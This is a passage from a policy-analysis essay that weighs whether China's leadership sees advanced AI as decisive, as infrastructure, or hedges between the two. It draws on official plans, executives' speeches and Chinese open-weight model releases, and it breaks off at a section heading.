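Some of the conduct that American critics stress is much less informative, because it is probably almost as likely if Beijing doesn't believe advanced AI will be decisive as if it does. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and the Select Committee described networks that smuggle in advanced chip technology. These findings, if correct, show that China wants better AI than it can build or legally buy. But a country that only wanted good, cheap models for its factories would also gain from copying American ones, and companies would do it for profit without any instruction from Beijing.

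The Homeland Security Committee itself draws a historical comparison with Huawei and ZTE, Chinese companies whose cheap equipment became embedded in American telephone networks before Washington acted. A government following that example would want its models to be good enough and very widely used, but would not particularly need to reach AGI first.

### Alibaba's talk of superintelligence

On 24 September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), told the company's developer conference in Hangzhou that AGI "now appears inevitable". In the full speech, available in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu said AI had already learned from people and was now learning to act for them. Next it would improve itself until it surpassed humans, which he called artificial superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* (2025) called this the first time a major Chinese technology company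 had seriously promoted superintelligence.

Johnson cites Wu's words and the launch of DeepSeek R1 as evidence that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". But Wu runs Alibaba, a company that sells cloud computing. In the same speech, he predicted that only five or six giant AI clouds would survive worldwide, described Alibaba's plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on infrastructure over three years, and promised to spend more. A forecast of superintelligence helps justify that spending to investors. Chan likewise distinguishes companies' talk of AGI from Chinese policymakers' goals.

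Wu also used the terms loosely. In September he described AGI as still to come, but six weeks later he told the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that it was "no longer just a concept but a present reality", as Zhang (2025) paraphrases him in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. The Hangzhou speech also gives some support to the infrastructure view, since Wu called tokens, the units of text that models process, the electricity of the future and said that Alibaba wanted its open models to become the Android of the AI era.

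Defenders can reply that Chinese executives don't speak as freely as American ones. The crackdown on technology platforms in 2020 began with Alibaba's affiliate, Ant Group, after the founder of both companies criticised financial regulators. Wu probably would not have talked about superintelligence in Hangzhou, and again at a state-backed conference, if he had expected officials to object. This is a fair point, but it shows only that officials tolerate such talk. A government that saw AI as infrastructure would also be glad to have a private company spend 380 billion yuan on data centres, and would have little reason to object to the chief executive's beliefs about the distant future.

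Beijing may be able to take over anything Alibaba builds, regardless of Wu's motives. That possibility matters for American policy, but it doesn't show what China's leaders now believe about advanced AI.

### Silence as evidence

Johnson twice attributes a belief about AGI to Xi that Xi did not state. Johnson writes that the 2018 speech "presupposed AGI ambitions even if the term itself was not used", and that the 2025 remarks were "a tacit endorsement" of AGI as attainable. Combined with the idea that a serious competitor would keep quiet, this makes the view hard to refute, because officials' silence about AGI counts as evidence that they are pursuing it, just as mentioning it would.

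Silence about AGI and talk about it can't both be evidence that Beijing believes advanced AI will be decisive, because if one makes that belief more likely, the other must make it less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government with this belief would keep quiet about AGI 60% of the time because it feared American controls. A government that saw AI as infrastructure would seldom have a reason to mention AGI, so suppose it would keep quiet 90% of the time.

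| What officials do | Chance, decisive view | Chance, infrastructure view | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the decisive view, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet about AGI | 60% | 90% | 2/3 | 50% → 40% |
| Name AGI as a goal | 40% | 10% | 4 | 50% → 80% |

Beijing's silence about AGI still counts against the view that it believes advanced AI will be decisive, although less than it would if governments had no motive to hide such a belief. Silence would support the view only if governments racing towards AGI talked about it less than governments with no interest in it, which seems unlikely. A strong motive for secrecy could at most make both kinds of government about equally likely to stay silent, in which case silence would not be evidence either way.

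Defenders of the view would therefore do better to drop the argument from silence and rely on what officials have written about AGI and on conduct that is hard to conceal. A government can easily leave a word out of a speech, but it would struggle to hide a decision to take computing power away from Alibaba's customers or to withdraw China's best models from foreign users. If Chinese models caught up with American ones and Beijing did neither over the following year or two, that would be strong evidence against the view, and the leadership's discretion would not explain the inaction.

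## The view that Beijing is undecided and keeps both options open

China's 2026 five-year plan has a line about AGI, and the next line calls for general-purpose and industry-specific models to advance in parallel, in the translation ChinaTalk quotes. Someone who thinks Beijing sees AI as decisive can stress AGI, and someone who thinks it sees AI as infrastructure can stress the industry-specific models. On the hedging view, Chinese leaders don't know which will matter more, so they are funding both.

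This view has two versions, which need different evidence. In one, the leaders are hedging on purpose. In the other, there is no single belief, because ministries, provinces and companies want different things and outsiders see only the combined result.

### Equal emphasis on development and security

The case for deliberate hedging starts from the official formula that the state places equal emphasis on development and security. Xi set out the idea in April 2014, at the first meeting of the National Security Commission. In the official English text, *A Holistic View of National Security* (2021), he calls development the foundation of security and security a precondition for development. He explained that a wealthy country can build a strong army, and a strong army can protect the country.

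Xi was talking about security in general, not AI, and listed 11 kinds, including ecological and nuclear security. Officials can attach such a broad formula to almost any policy, so its presence in a rule on AI is weak evidence of what they think about AI in particular.

The state's commitment to equal emphasis on development and security was added to the rules on generative AI after companies and academics objected to a stricter draft. That draft, which the CAC published in April 2023, required developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which is practically impossible for a model trained on text from the internet. The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), came out in July under the names of seven agencies and asked only for "effective measures" to improve the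 data. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, class the new Article 3, which contains the commitment, as one of three pro-business additions and note that the fines in the draft had disappeared.

In 2023, "equal emphasis" accompanied a retreat from control. In August 2026, Webster used the same formula to warn against expecting too much openness. Xi had encouraged open source in his July speech but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concluded that the government wanted both and "has not yet decided precisely how it will strike a balance". Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, pointed out that Xi ended with an old saying about wise people adapting to change. Sheehan took this to mean that the current plan would last only as long as current circumstances, though he admitted he might be reading too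 much into it.

Others think Beijing's priorities are more settled. In its weekly briefing *Regulating open source* (2026), the research firm Trivium China interpreted the same speech as putting stability ahead of any near-term gains.

Even if Webster is right, he has shown that Beijing is undecided about how much risk to accept, not about whether AI will decide the balance of power. A government that was sure AI was infrastructure would still have to decide how much hacking to tolerate in return for the benefits of open models.

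*China's next five-year bet on AI* comes closer to describing what the leaders believe. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, wrote it shortly before the five-year plan appeared. She says the leadership considers AI "unlike any other general-purpose technology" and expects it to raise productivity in every sector and to help with problems as different as an ageing population and climate change. She also says Beijing frames AI both as a global public good and as "the ultimate weapon in international competition".

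If Chinese leaders mean both descriptions, the infrastructure view is too simple, since people don't usually describe infrastructure such as electricity as an ultimate weapon. But the leaders may be tailoring the descriptions to different audiences, calling AI a public good when they address foreign governments and a weapon when they address officials and scientists at home. Arcesati doesn't claim that Beijing is undecided. Most of her essay is about diffusion and self-reliance in chips, and she thinks the countries that put AI to use successfully will lead the AI revolution. Her evidence suggests that Beijing doesn't see AI as just another technology, but it doesn't show that Chinese leaders are torn between two beliefs.

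### When hedging makes sense

Johnson, in the Jamestown Foundation article on AGI, sees breakthroughs and deployment as inseparable. A government could therefore pursue both without being undecided, so most of what Beijing does is not evidence of indecision. Hedging shows up only where the two goals compete and a government has to give up some of one to get more of the other, for example when the same chips could either train a new model or serve hospitals, or when publishing a model would win foreign users but give away know-how.

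Some invented scores, out of ten, for how well China would do show when splitting the difference is sensible:

| Policy | If AI proves decisive | If AI proves to be infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Race to the frontier | 8 | 3 |
| Spread AI widely | 1 | 9 |
| Some of each | 6 | 7 |

Let p be the probability that Chinese leaders give to AI proving decisive. The expected scores are then 3 + 5p for racing, 9 − 8p for spreading and 7 − p for hedging by doing some of each. Hedging scores highest when p is between about 29% and 67%. Leaders might therefore hedge whether they thought AI was somewhat more likely than not to be decisive or somewhat unlikely to be, and an outsider couldn't tell which they believed just from seeing them hedge.

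The result also assumes that a country making a half-hearted effort could still catch up later. Suppose AI began to improve so quickly that a country that hedged would score only 3 instead of 6 if AI proved decisive. Its expected score would become 7 − 4p, and hedging would not be the best policy at any value of p. A government that hedges is therefore either betting that it can still catch up or failing to notice that it can't. If AI progress speeds up, a hedge that was prudent in 2024 could be reckless in 2027, even if nobody in Beijing has changed their mind.

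### No single belief to find

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, from early 2025, stages a debate between a Believer, who says China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer cites a People's Daily article from that February in which Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The Believer also points out that DeepSeek's founder met Xi within weeks of the company's success.

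The Skeptic replies that hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. When the industry ministry offered funding for AGI, it grouped AGI with the metaverse, and the projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 AI chips. In 2023 Baidu had to wait months for permission to open its chatbot to the public, which would be odd if Beijing saw the company as competing in a race.

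They also disagree about chips. The Believer says China would build giant clusters if it had enough chips. The Skeptic answers that by one estimate China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, but spread them over many small clusters, some barely used, because nobody believed in AGI enough to bring them together.

ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but called the question flawed because it "assumes a monolith where none exists". Start-up founders dreamed of AGI, policymakers wanted practical results, and investors wavered.

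The point that China is not a monolith is a good one, but it applies to the country more than to Beijing. ChinaTalk describes a split mainly between companies and the government, with policymakers mostly agreeing with one another. The infrastructure view could therefore still describe the central leadership, at least as of early 2025. Showing that Beijing itself has no single belief would require evidence of disagreement within the state.

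Parts of the Chinese state disagree about the value of large models. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu 2025) quotes the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, who said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real production tools. The National Development and Reform Commission was meanwhile promoting AI across the economy. Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, called the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance, and complained that enthusiasm for large models had pushed basic research aside. So an official who believes in AGI may not want more money for large models.

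Provincial leaders have their own motives. The Party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region that matters little to Chinese AI, declared that the region "cannot be absent" from the industry. In July 2025 Xi asked a conference whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric cars. He may regard a new provincial data centre as a waste of money, which is a reason not to treat it as evidence of what he thinks.

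Officials can also use the same words for opposite purposes. Sheehan writes that people throughout the system cite Xi to advance their own goals, in regulatory fights and in grant applications. A formula that gives equal weight to development and security suits this, because the CAC can quote one half and the NDRC the other. It may have entered the 2023 rules as a compromise between agencies rather than a statement of what anyone believed. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) notes that the NDRC signed those rules second, after the CAC, a sign of its growing influence.

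But rivalry between ministries can explain only so much, because ministries that normally compete with each other act together when Chinese leaders feel strongly enough. During the technology crackdown that began in 2020, the authorities stopped Ant Group's stock-market listing, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi, all within about a year. If the ministries are still working against each other on AI, the most likely reason is that the leaders haven't told them to stop. The leaders may be undecided, or they may not think the disagreements are important enough to settle.

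### Does the view fit any conduct?

Critics can fairly object that hedging could explain anything Beijing does. If Beijing loosens a rule, it is keeping one option open, and if it tightens the rule, it is keeping the other open. Since no conduct could show this view to be wrong, conduct that fits it is only weak evidence for it.

To see why, suppose an observer gives each of the three views an equal chance and then watches Beijing for a year. The table gives invented probabilities for what Beijing would do under each view, with two versions of the hedging view. The specific version predicts that Beijing will loosen and tighten controls at the same time, in ways it can easily undo. The vague version gives every outcome the same probability.

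| What Beijing does over the year | Decisive view | Infrastructure view | Hedging view, specific | Hedging view, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly loosens | 10% | 55% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly tightens | 60% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| Does both, in ways it can undo | 25% | 20% | 65% | 25% |
| Changes little | 5% | 20% | 15% | 25% |

If Beijing does both, the probability of the specific version of the hedging view rises from 33% to 59%. The vague version rises only to 36%, even though it is also consistent with that outcome. If Beijing mostly tightens, the specific version falls to 13% and the vague one only to 28%. People who hold the hedging view should therefore commit to the specific version, because evidence can move its probability further in either direction.

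The events of October 2026 seem to fit the predicted pattern. On 22 October, six days after the government proposed its new export controls, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The government had created a way to stop such releases and almost immediately let some through.

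But both of the other views can explain this fairly easily. A government that saw AI as infrastructure might require exports to be registered and approve nearly all of them, as governments do with many goods. One that saw AI as decisive might approve models some way behind the frontier and hold back better ones. Approvals would be clearer evidence of hedging if officials approved a model, later blocked one of similar strength because circumstances had changed, and then resumed approvals.

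Vague wording is another sign of hedging, since officials can change how they apply a rule without rewriting it. In January 2026 they told companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips only when "necessary" and did not define the word. The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026) suggested that this left room to loosen the limits later. Yet the same article concluded that Beijing had chosen to put protecting Chinese chipmakers first. Beijing may therefore have settled its priority while keeping some flexibility in how it applies the limits.

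The most serious rival explanation for mixed conduct comes from the Carnegie Endowment, which argues that Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. From 2017 until early 2025, China's confidence in its technology and the state of its economy rose and fell together, so policy went through fairly clear phases. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, the AI companies looked strong while the economy remained weak. Beijing then had reasons both to tighten and to loosen control, and none of them required doubt about how important AI would become.

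The two explanations imply different timing for policy changes. If Beijing is hedging about AI, its policy should change mainly after news about AI, such as a model with a surprising new ability. If the Carnegie Endowment is right, an economic recovery should bring tighter controls even in a year when the models hardly improve. So far the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because controls tightened in 2026 as Chinese models were getting closer to the frontier, which is both news about AI and a reason for confidence.

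### What would count against it

A large commitment that Beijing couldn't easily reverse would be strong evidence against deliberate hedging. For example, Beijing might pool companies' computing power, as Chan expected a racing government to do, or give companies a lasting legal right to publish any model they liked. ChinaTalk said in 2025 it would watch for the government or major investors radically centralising resources while changing their tone in public.

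Inaction by Beijing could also count against the hedging view. A government keeps an option open so that it can use it, so a hedging government should react when it learns something important. If AI began to improve much faster and Beijing went on exactly as before, it would look more like a government that had never taken the decisive view seriously than one weighing two possibilities. Defenders of the hedging view should say in advance how long they would wait before drawing that conclusion.

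The idea that Beijing has no single belief would be hard to defend if agencies with opposite jobs suddenly moved in the same direction. This would happen if, for example, the NDRC slowed the adoption of AI in factories to free chips for training while the CAC let the leading developers skip its tests. Neither agency would do that on its own, so someone above them would have to have settled on a view.

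## What the official plans ask for

Even when Chinese ministries and provinces want different things from AI, they take guidance from the same few central documents. The two most important now are the State Council's opinions on AI+, from August 2025, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026. Both are mostly about getting people to use AI, though the Five-Year Plan also has a short, disputed line on general AI.

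### The AI+ targets

The State Council (2025) addressed its opinions on AI, a common type of Chinese policy directive, to every provincial government and ministry. It picked six areas for AI: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. Its instructions cover crop breeding, factory design, virtual teachers, help with diagnosis in clinics and new research methods in philosophy.

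| Year | Goal |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Broad and deep use of AI in the six areas; penetration of smart devices and AI agents above 70% |
| 2030 | Penetration above 90%; the "intelligent economy" a major source of growth |
| 2035 | China fully in a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "smart society" |

It is unclear what the percentages are percentages of. For both years, the Chinese text uses the word 普及率, which means how widespread something is, and applies it to smart devices, agents and other applications. Smart devices alone include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, noted that the State Council gave no guidance on how to measure the rate. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan writes that he asked several people, some of them Chinese with a legal or policy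 background, whether the 70% applied to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear.

The choice of measure could decide whether China meets the target. For example, if a city has 1,000 firms of 100 workers each, and ten workers at each of 800 firms use AI agents, penetration is 80% counted by firm and 8% counted by worker. If officials count devices, a phone might qualify if its maker installs an AI assistant, even if the owner never opens it. Sheehan thought the targets were close to impossible to hit, but that this hardly mattered because their purpose is to send a signal.

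After the six areas, the State Council lists eight things AI needs in order to spread, such as data, talent and regulation. One of the eight is models, where it calls for basic theory, new architectures, more efficient training and work on several technical approaches at once. On compute, it wants better Chinese chips and progress on very large computing clusters, which a government racing towards AGI would want too. It also wants computing power to be cheap and easy for everyone to use. On open source, it tells officials to support developer communities and to encourage universities to count open-source work towards students' credits and lecturers' records. Chan pointed out in his newsletter High Capacity that the document doesn't refer directly to AGI.

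Sheehan thought most of the material on compute, data and talent repeated existing policy. The academic credit for open-source work was new but minor. He thought the passages on data might matter more. They call for opening up publicly funded copyrighted work and for copyright rules that suit AI development, and he suggested that judges could take this as a hint to let companies train models on copyrighted material. The document was also the highest-level one in which he had seen the government directly address unemployment caused by AI. A government that expects AI to reach ordinary workplaces soon would naturally worry about this, whatever it thinks about AGI.

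### A clause of twelve characters

A five-year plan outranks a directive like the AI+ opinions and covers nearly everything the government hopes to do in the period. In Chapter 12 of the National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), after a line encouraging innovation in agents, robots and other kinds of AI, comes this clause:

探索通用人工智能发展路径

The phrase literally means "explore general artificial intelligence development paths". The ambiguous word is 通用, translated here as "general". According to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translators translate 通用人工智能 as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on the context.

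Johanna Costigan argues for "general-purpose" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She reads "general" as describing the tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence. She also points out that the annual work report, which the premier delivered at the same meeting, doesn't mention general AI. She concludes that general AI was important enough for the five-year plan but not pressing enough for the annual report.

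In Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer reads the phrase as a cautious reference to AGI. She takes "explore" as a sign that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current models is the only route to more general AI. The newsletter aisafetychina (2026), in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, accepts either translation and agrees that "explore" implies no deadline and no confidence in any one method.

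The rest of the plan clarifies the clause a little. The planners use the same word, 通用, for the general-purpose models in the next sentence and for a universal quantum computer elsewhere, which favours Costigan's translation. But Alibaba and DeepSeek already sell general-purpose models, and the planners want companies to go on developing them, so they would have little need to explore paths to such models. The clause therefore probably refers to AI more general than today's, without specifying that it must match people at most intellectual work.

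Chinese officials have been similarly loose with the phrase. GovAI quotes a definition from the state-run Economic Daily, which describes a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That sounds like more than a useful chatbot. But Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, said ChatGPT had hastened the arrival of the era of general AI, and then talked about changes to the division of labour in industry.

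Another passage in the National People's Congress plan uses a stronger verb. In a box on frontier research, the planners list building (构建) a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as a goal under brain science. The AI entry in the same box covers chips, software, model architectures, algorithms, data and safety, but not general intelligence. The brain-science goal is hard to dismiss as a quirk of translation, but the box also includes fusion power and a possible research station on the moon. It seems to be a list of long-term scientific ambitions, and the planners do not single out general intelligence as the one that will decide the balance of power.

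Explicitly naming AGI as a goal would be fairly strong evidence for the decisive view, but a government that saw AI as infrastructure could easily write this clause about useful, flexible software. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a government had a 70% chance of writing the clause under the decisive view and a 40% chance under the infrastructure view, the clause would raise the probability of the decisive view only from 50% to 64%.

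### Earlier uses of the phrase

Trivium China called the clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the same phrase appeared in the State Council's AI development plan of July 2017, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls seminal. The Jamestown Foundation takes that plan's line on mathematical models as evidence that the Party has always considered AGI part of the frontier, while Chan considers it a single passing mention. The line is too short to be strong evidence for either reading.

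| Date | Document | What it contains on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | State Council's AI development plan | One research topic, on mathematical models and theories |
| April 2023 | Statement from a Politburo meeting | Attach importance to its development, and guard against risks |
| August 2025 | AI+ opinions | Nothing direct |
| March 2026 | Premier's work report | Nothing |
| March 2026 | Five-Year Plan | Explore paths for its development |

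The main goals of the 2017 plan were about China's rank among AI powers. According to the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, China was to draw level with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields by 2025 and become the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. A government with that last goal clearly cared about more than adopting AI, but it could have the same goal for any major industry. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* recalls that the project's translators wrote in one commentary at the time that the plan was "not a moonshot", and in another described it as a bureaucratic manoeuvre by its authors.

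The Politburo's wording of April 2023 is the most favorable to general AI of the five. At their quarterly meeting on social and economic development, its members said that China should "attach importance" to developing general AI while paying attention to risk, as translated in the South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. They were reacting to ChatGPT, which had appeared five months before, and the setting suggests that they had growth in mind. When the Politburo held a study session on AI two years later, the official headline, in Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), included the instruction to be "strongly oriented toward applications".

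Official interest in general AI has fluctuated since 2017. It increased after ChatGPT, gave way to interest in applications in 2025 and returned in a modest form in 2026. But the phrase has moved up from a specialised AI plan in 2017 to the plan for the whole country.

### How a plan reaches an official's desk

A five-year plan sets goals but doesn't attach a legal penalty to each one. In the closing chapters, the National People's Congress distinguishes two kinds of goal. For binding targets, and for tasks such as environmental protection and public services, the government makes particular departments and localities responsible. For "anticipatory" targets and industrial development, officials only have to create favourable conditions. Most of the planners' goals for AI are of the second kind.

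The planners want 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G, and they give a figure in gigawatts for nuclear power. The chapters on AI have no comparable figure and don't repeat the 70% and 90% adoption targets from the AI+ opinions. The planners may have doubted those targets or seen no need to repeat them.

But Chinese officials respond to soft targets too, because their careers depend on pleasing superiors. The plan requires every region and department to report its progress to the Party leadership, and the Party assesses officials partly on results. Sheehan compares the process to a call and response, in which the leadership signals that a technology is a priority and local officials do whatever they can to show support, hoping for better evaluations and faster promotion.

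After the 2017 plan, for example, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about $1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund and offered each firm that moved there a 5 million yuan subsidy. Police in one Beijing district spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras. Much of this spending is wasteful, in Sheehan's account, but a campaign can still be worth the money if the technology is useful enough in enough places.

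The 2025 targets have spread in the same way. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) copied the 90% goal for 2030 and added one of its own, a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan. Chongqing's leaders could adopt the 90% goal without knowing what it measured or having any opinion about AGI.

National plans also adopt ideas from cities and companies. *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope 2025) traces the "AI+" label to at least 2016. Shanghai opened a pilot zone in 2019 that combined AI with manufacturing, transport and other fields, and the city of Beijing promoted "AI+health" in 2020. The label did not appear in the premier's national work report until 2024. The State Council's AI+ opinions therefore partly endorsed what cities and companies had already been doing for years, which makes them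 weaker evidence of a new strategic decision than their date suggests.

The state also uses money to advance its plans. Under the plan, central funds go first to the major projects and tasks it names, and planners are to help those projects get land and quick approval. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale described how financial incentives lead companies to follow the state's wishes without being ordered to, because doing so costs them the least. The finance ministry had proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids, and energy subsidies had reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centres that used Chinese AI chips.

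These incentives can also lead to poor planning. Schaefer told the same forum that local governments had raced to build data centres to hit digital targets, often with little thought for electricity or demand. In the new plan, the central government tries to regain control over their location and wants a national network to send work to idle machines.

### How AI+ has gone so far

The first response came within two weeks of the AI+ opinions, when, according to Hope, the National Energy Administration and the NDRC issued their own document on AI in energy, with the aim of reaching a world-leading level by 2030. A few days later, a vice-minister of industry promised a similar plan for manufacturing. In December 2025 the Party's annual economic conference called for officials to "deepen and expand" AI+, and the premier's work report in March 2026 called for faster adoption of agents, according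 to the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026). The government also added AI devices to that year's subsidies for consumer goods, which should help meet the penetration target if phones count towards it.

These steps show that officials have been busy, but not how many people or firms use AI. The best-known figure of 2026 is a forecast by the head of the NDRC, Zheng Shanjie, who said in March that AI-related industries would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to aisafetychina. The 2017 plan gave the same figure for AI-related industries in 2030. Zheng may have based his forecast on new calculations, but the match is a reason not to treat it as a measure of recent progress.

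Schaefer gave a more useful figure from a state-backed research institute, which put China's rate of cloud use at about 28%, against roughly 60% in the United States. Cloud use measures AI use only indirectly, but the gap makes wide adoption harder. Large providers such as Alibaba and Huawei can share scarce AI chips among many customers, which is more efficient than scattering the chips across office servers. Sun reported that Alibaba's clusters of Chinese chips served more than 400 clients, which shows real demand but is a tiny number for an economy of China's size.

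Adoption could be high even if use is very light. Many state firms and local governments installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and Sheehan cites a newsletter that found their use "shallow, narrow, and slow" a few months later. Hope quotes a Zhejiang University professor who called existing combinations of AI with other fields superficial. Both judgments date from 2025, before the current generation of agents, so practice may well have improved. But the officials who report adoption still have a career interest in high figures, and the lack of an agreed definition of penetration makes such figures easier to produce.

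Sheehan leaned towards thinking the campaign would disappoint, mainly for lack of money. Local government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and investment in Chinese AI companies had dropped from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. Financing has since recovered somewhat. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society told the DigiChina forum in March 2026 that some banks were aiming to increase loans to innovative companies by around 30%, and that chip designers and model developers were raising money on the stock market. But this financing doesn't pay for county hospitals to install AI and train their doctors.

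China Electronics News acknowledged in August that China was still catching up in some technologies and didn't have enough computing power. Poor results would therefore be weak evidence that Beijing cares little about adoption.

### What a public plan can hide

Analysts who read the Five-Year Plan as a whole have interpreted it differently. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concluded that Beijing was treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritizing practical uses. Schaefer, in the Trivium China note, concluded that China's leaders see the next five years as a "decisive window for technological competition". Both can be right, since a country can compete in applications. The planners themselves describe diffusion in competitive terms when they write of seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial application (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点).

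Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute found 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, while aisafetychina counted 30. On either count, AI has become much more important to the planners, which no one disputes, but word counts don't show what Beijing believes about frontier AI.

Julian Gewirtz, an analyst whom Sheehan cites, has raised the more serious problem that the public emphasis on applications might be meant to hide an effort to build AGI. Sheehan replied that this can't be ruled out, but that AI+ would be the Party's largest push to direct scarce money, chips, talent and official energy over the next few years. If the Party directs them towards applications, applications are probably its priority.

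The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that an AGI project would need the same kind of push. A campaign to spread AI has to be public because officials across the country need to know what their superiors want. A project to build AGI would need a few laboratories, many good chips and people who could keep it secret. Beijing could run both at once, so the absence of AGI from the AI+ opinions is weak evidence for choosing between the views.

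The texts offer little support for the hedging view either, because Chinese planners like to cover everything. This plan also encourages yachts and camper-van holidays, and adding half a sentence on general AI took almost no effort.

The texts are more informative about computing power, which both goals need. The National People's Congress plan calls for cheaper computing power for small and medium-sized firms, and for officials to study the case for building "ultra-large-scale" AI clusters (论证建设超大规模智算集群), a cautious wording that commits nobody to building one. Beijing would probably have gone further on the clusters if it were certain about AGI, but would have had less reason to mention them if it were certain AGI didn't matter. Neither the plan's section on compute nor the one in the AI+ opinions says who should come first if there aren't enough chips for both.

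## Why Beijing has let companies publish their model weights

The official plans encourage open source, but they don't tell any company to publish a model. Chinese companies have published most of their best models since January 2025, and people who think Beijing considers AI decisive have to explain why it let them. The companies had good reasons of their own to publish, so the government mostly just had to allow it.

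### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step, on 20 January 2025. Soon afterwards Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues note that DeepSeek let people use, change and pass on R1 almost freely, though it had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use of its V3 model a month earlier. Alibaba made a similar change with Qwen3 in April 2025, after restricting some earlier Qwen models to research. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 followed in July.

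The 2026 releases were much stronger. DeepSeek published V4, and in June Z.ai published GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps. The US government's testers, however, put it about half a year behind. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded its weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as K2.

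Companies have kept publishing model weights since then. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September and an updated version in October, the same week the government proposed its export controls. In November Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open model in the world according to *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026).

### Why the companies publish

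Z.ai kept its main model's weights private in 2024. Li Zixuan, who runs its product strategy, said in an interview quoted by the Jamestown Foundation that R1 changed the leadership's mind by showing that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its paid service. He also said that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to enter the American market.

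Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones, according to the technology blog Interconnected. By July 2026 Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times. Such attention helps a start-up raise money and recruit, and researchers at these companies also gain standing among their peers abroad.

The companies are also short of chips to serve their users. Moonshot had to pause new sign-ups when K3 came out. DeepSeek charges half price outside peak hours to spread demand over the day. When DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1 Flash, it invited anyone with about 2,000 AI chips and suitable storage to get in touch about running the model at scale. It would have had less reason to do this if it had plenty of computing power of its own.

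Companies with more computing power have been less open, which fits this commercial explanation. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, sold Qwen 3 Max only through its own service. In January 2026, Chinese media reported a dispute inside the company between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted revenue. Alibaba held back the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 but returned to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, as Webster notes. This variation would be hard to explain if Beijing had ordered companies to be open.

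Moonshot's licence for K3 is another sign that the companies put their own interests first. It requires any firm with more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a deal with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Interconnected points out that this gives Washington something to regulate. An American firm that signs a contract with Moonshot is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, which is less clear if it only downloads free files. If Beijing were directing these releases to spread Chinese AI as far as possible, it would probably have objected to the clause.

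### What the state has done

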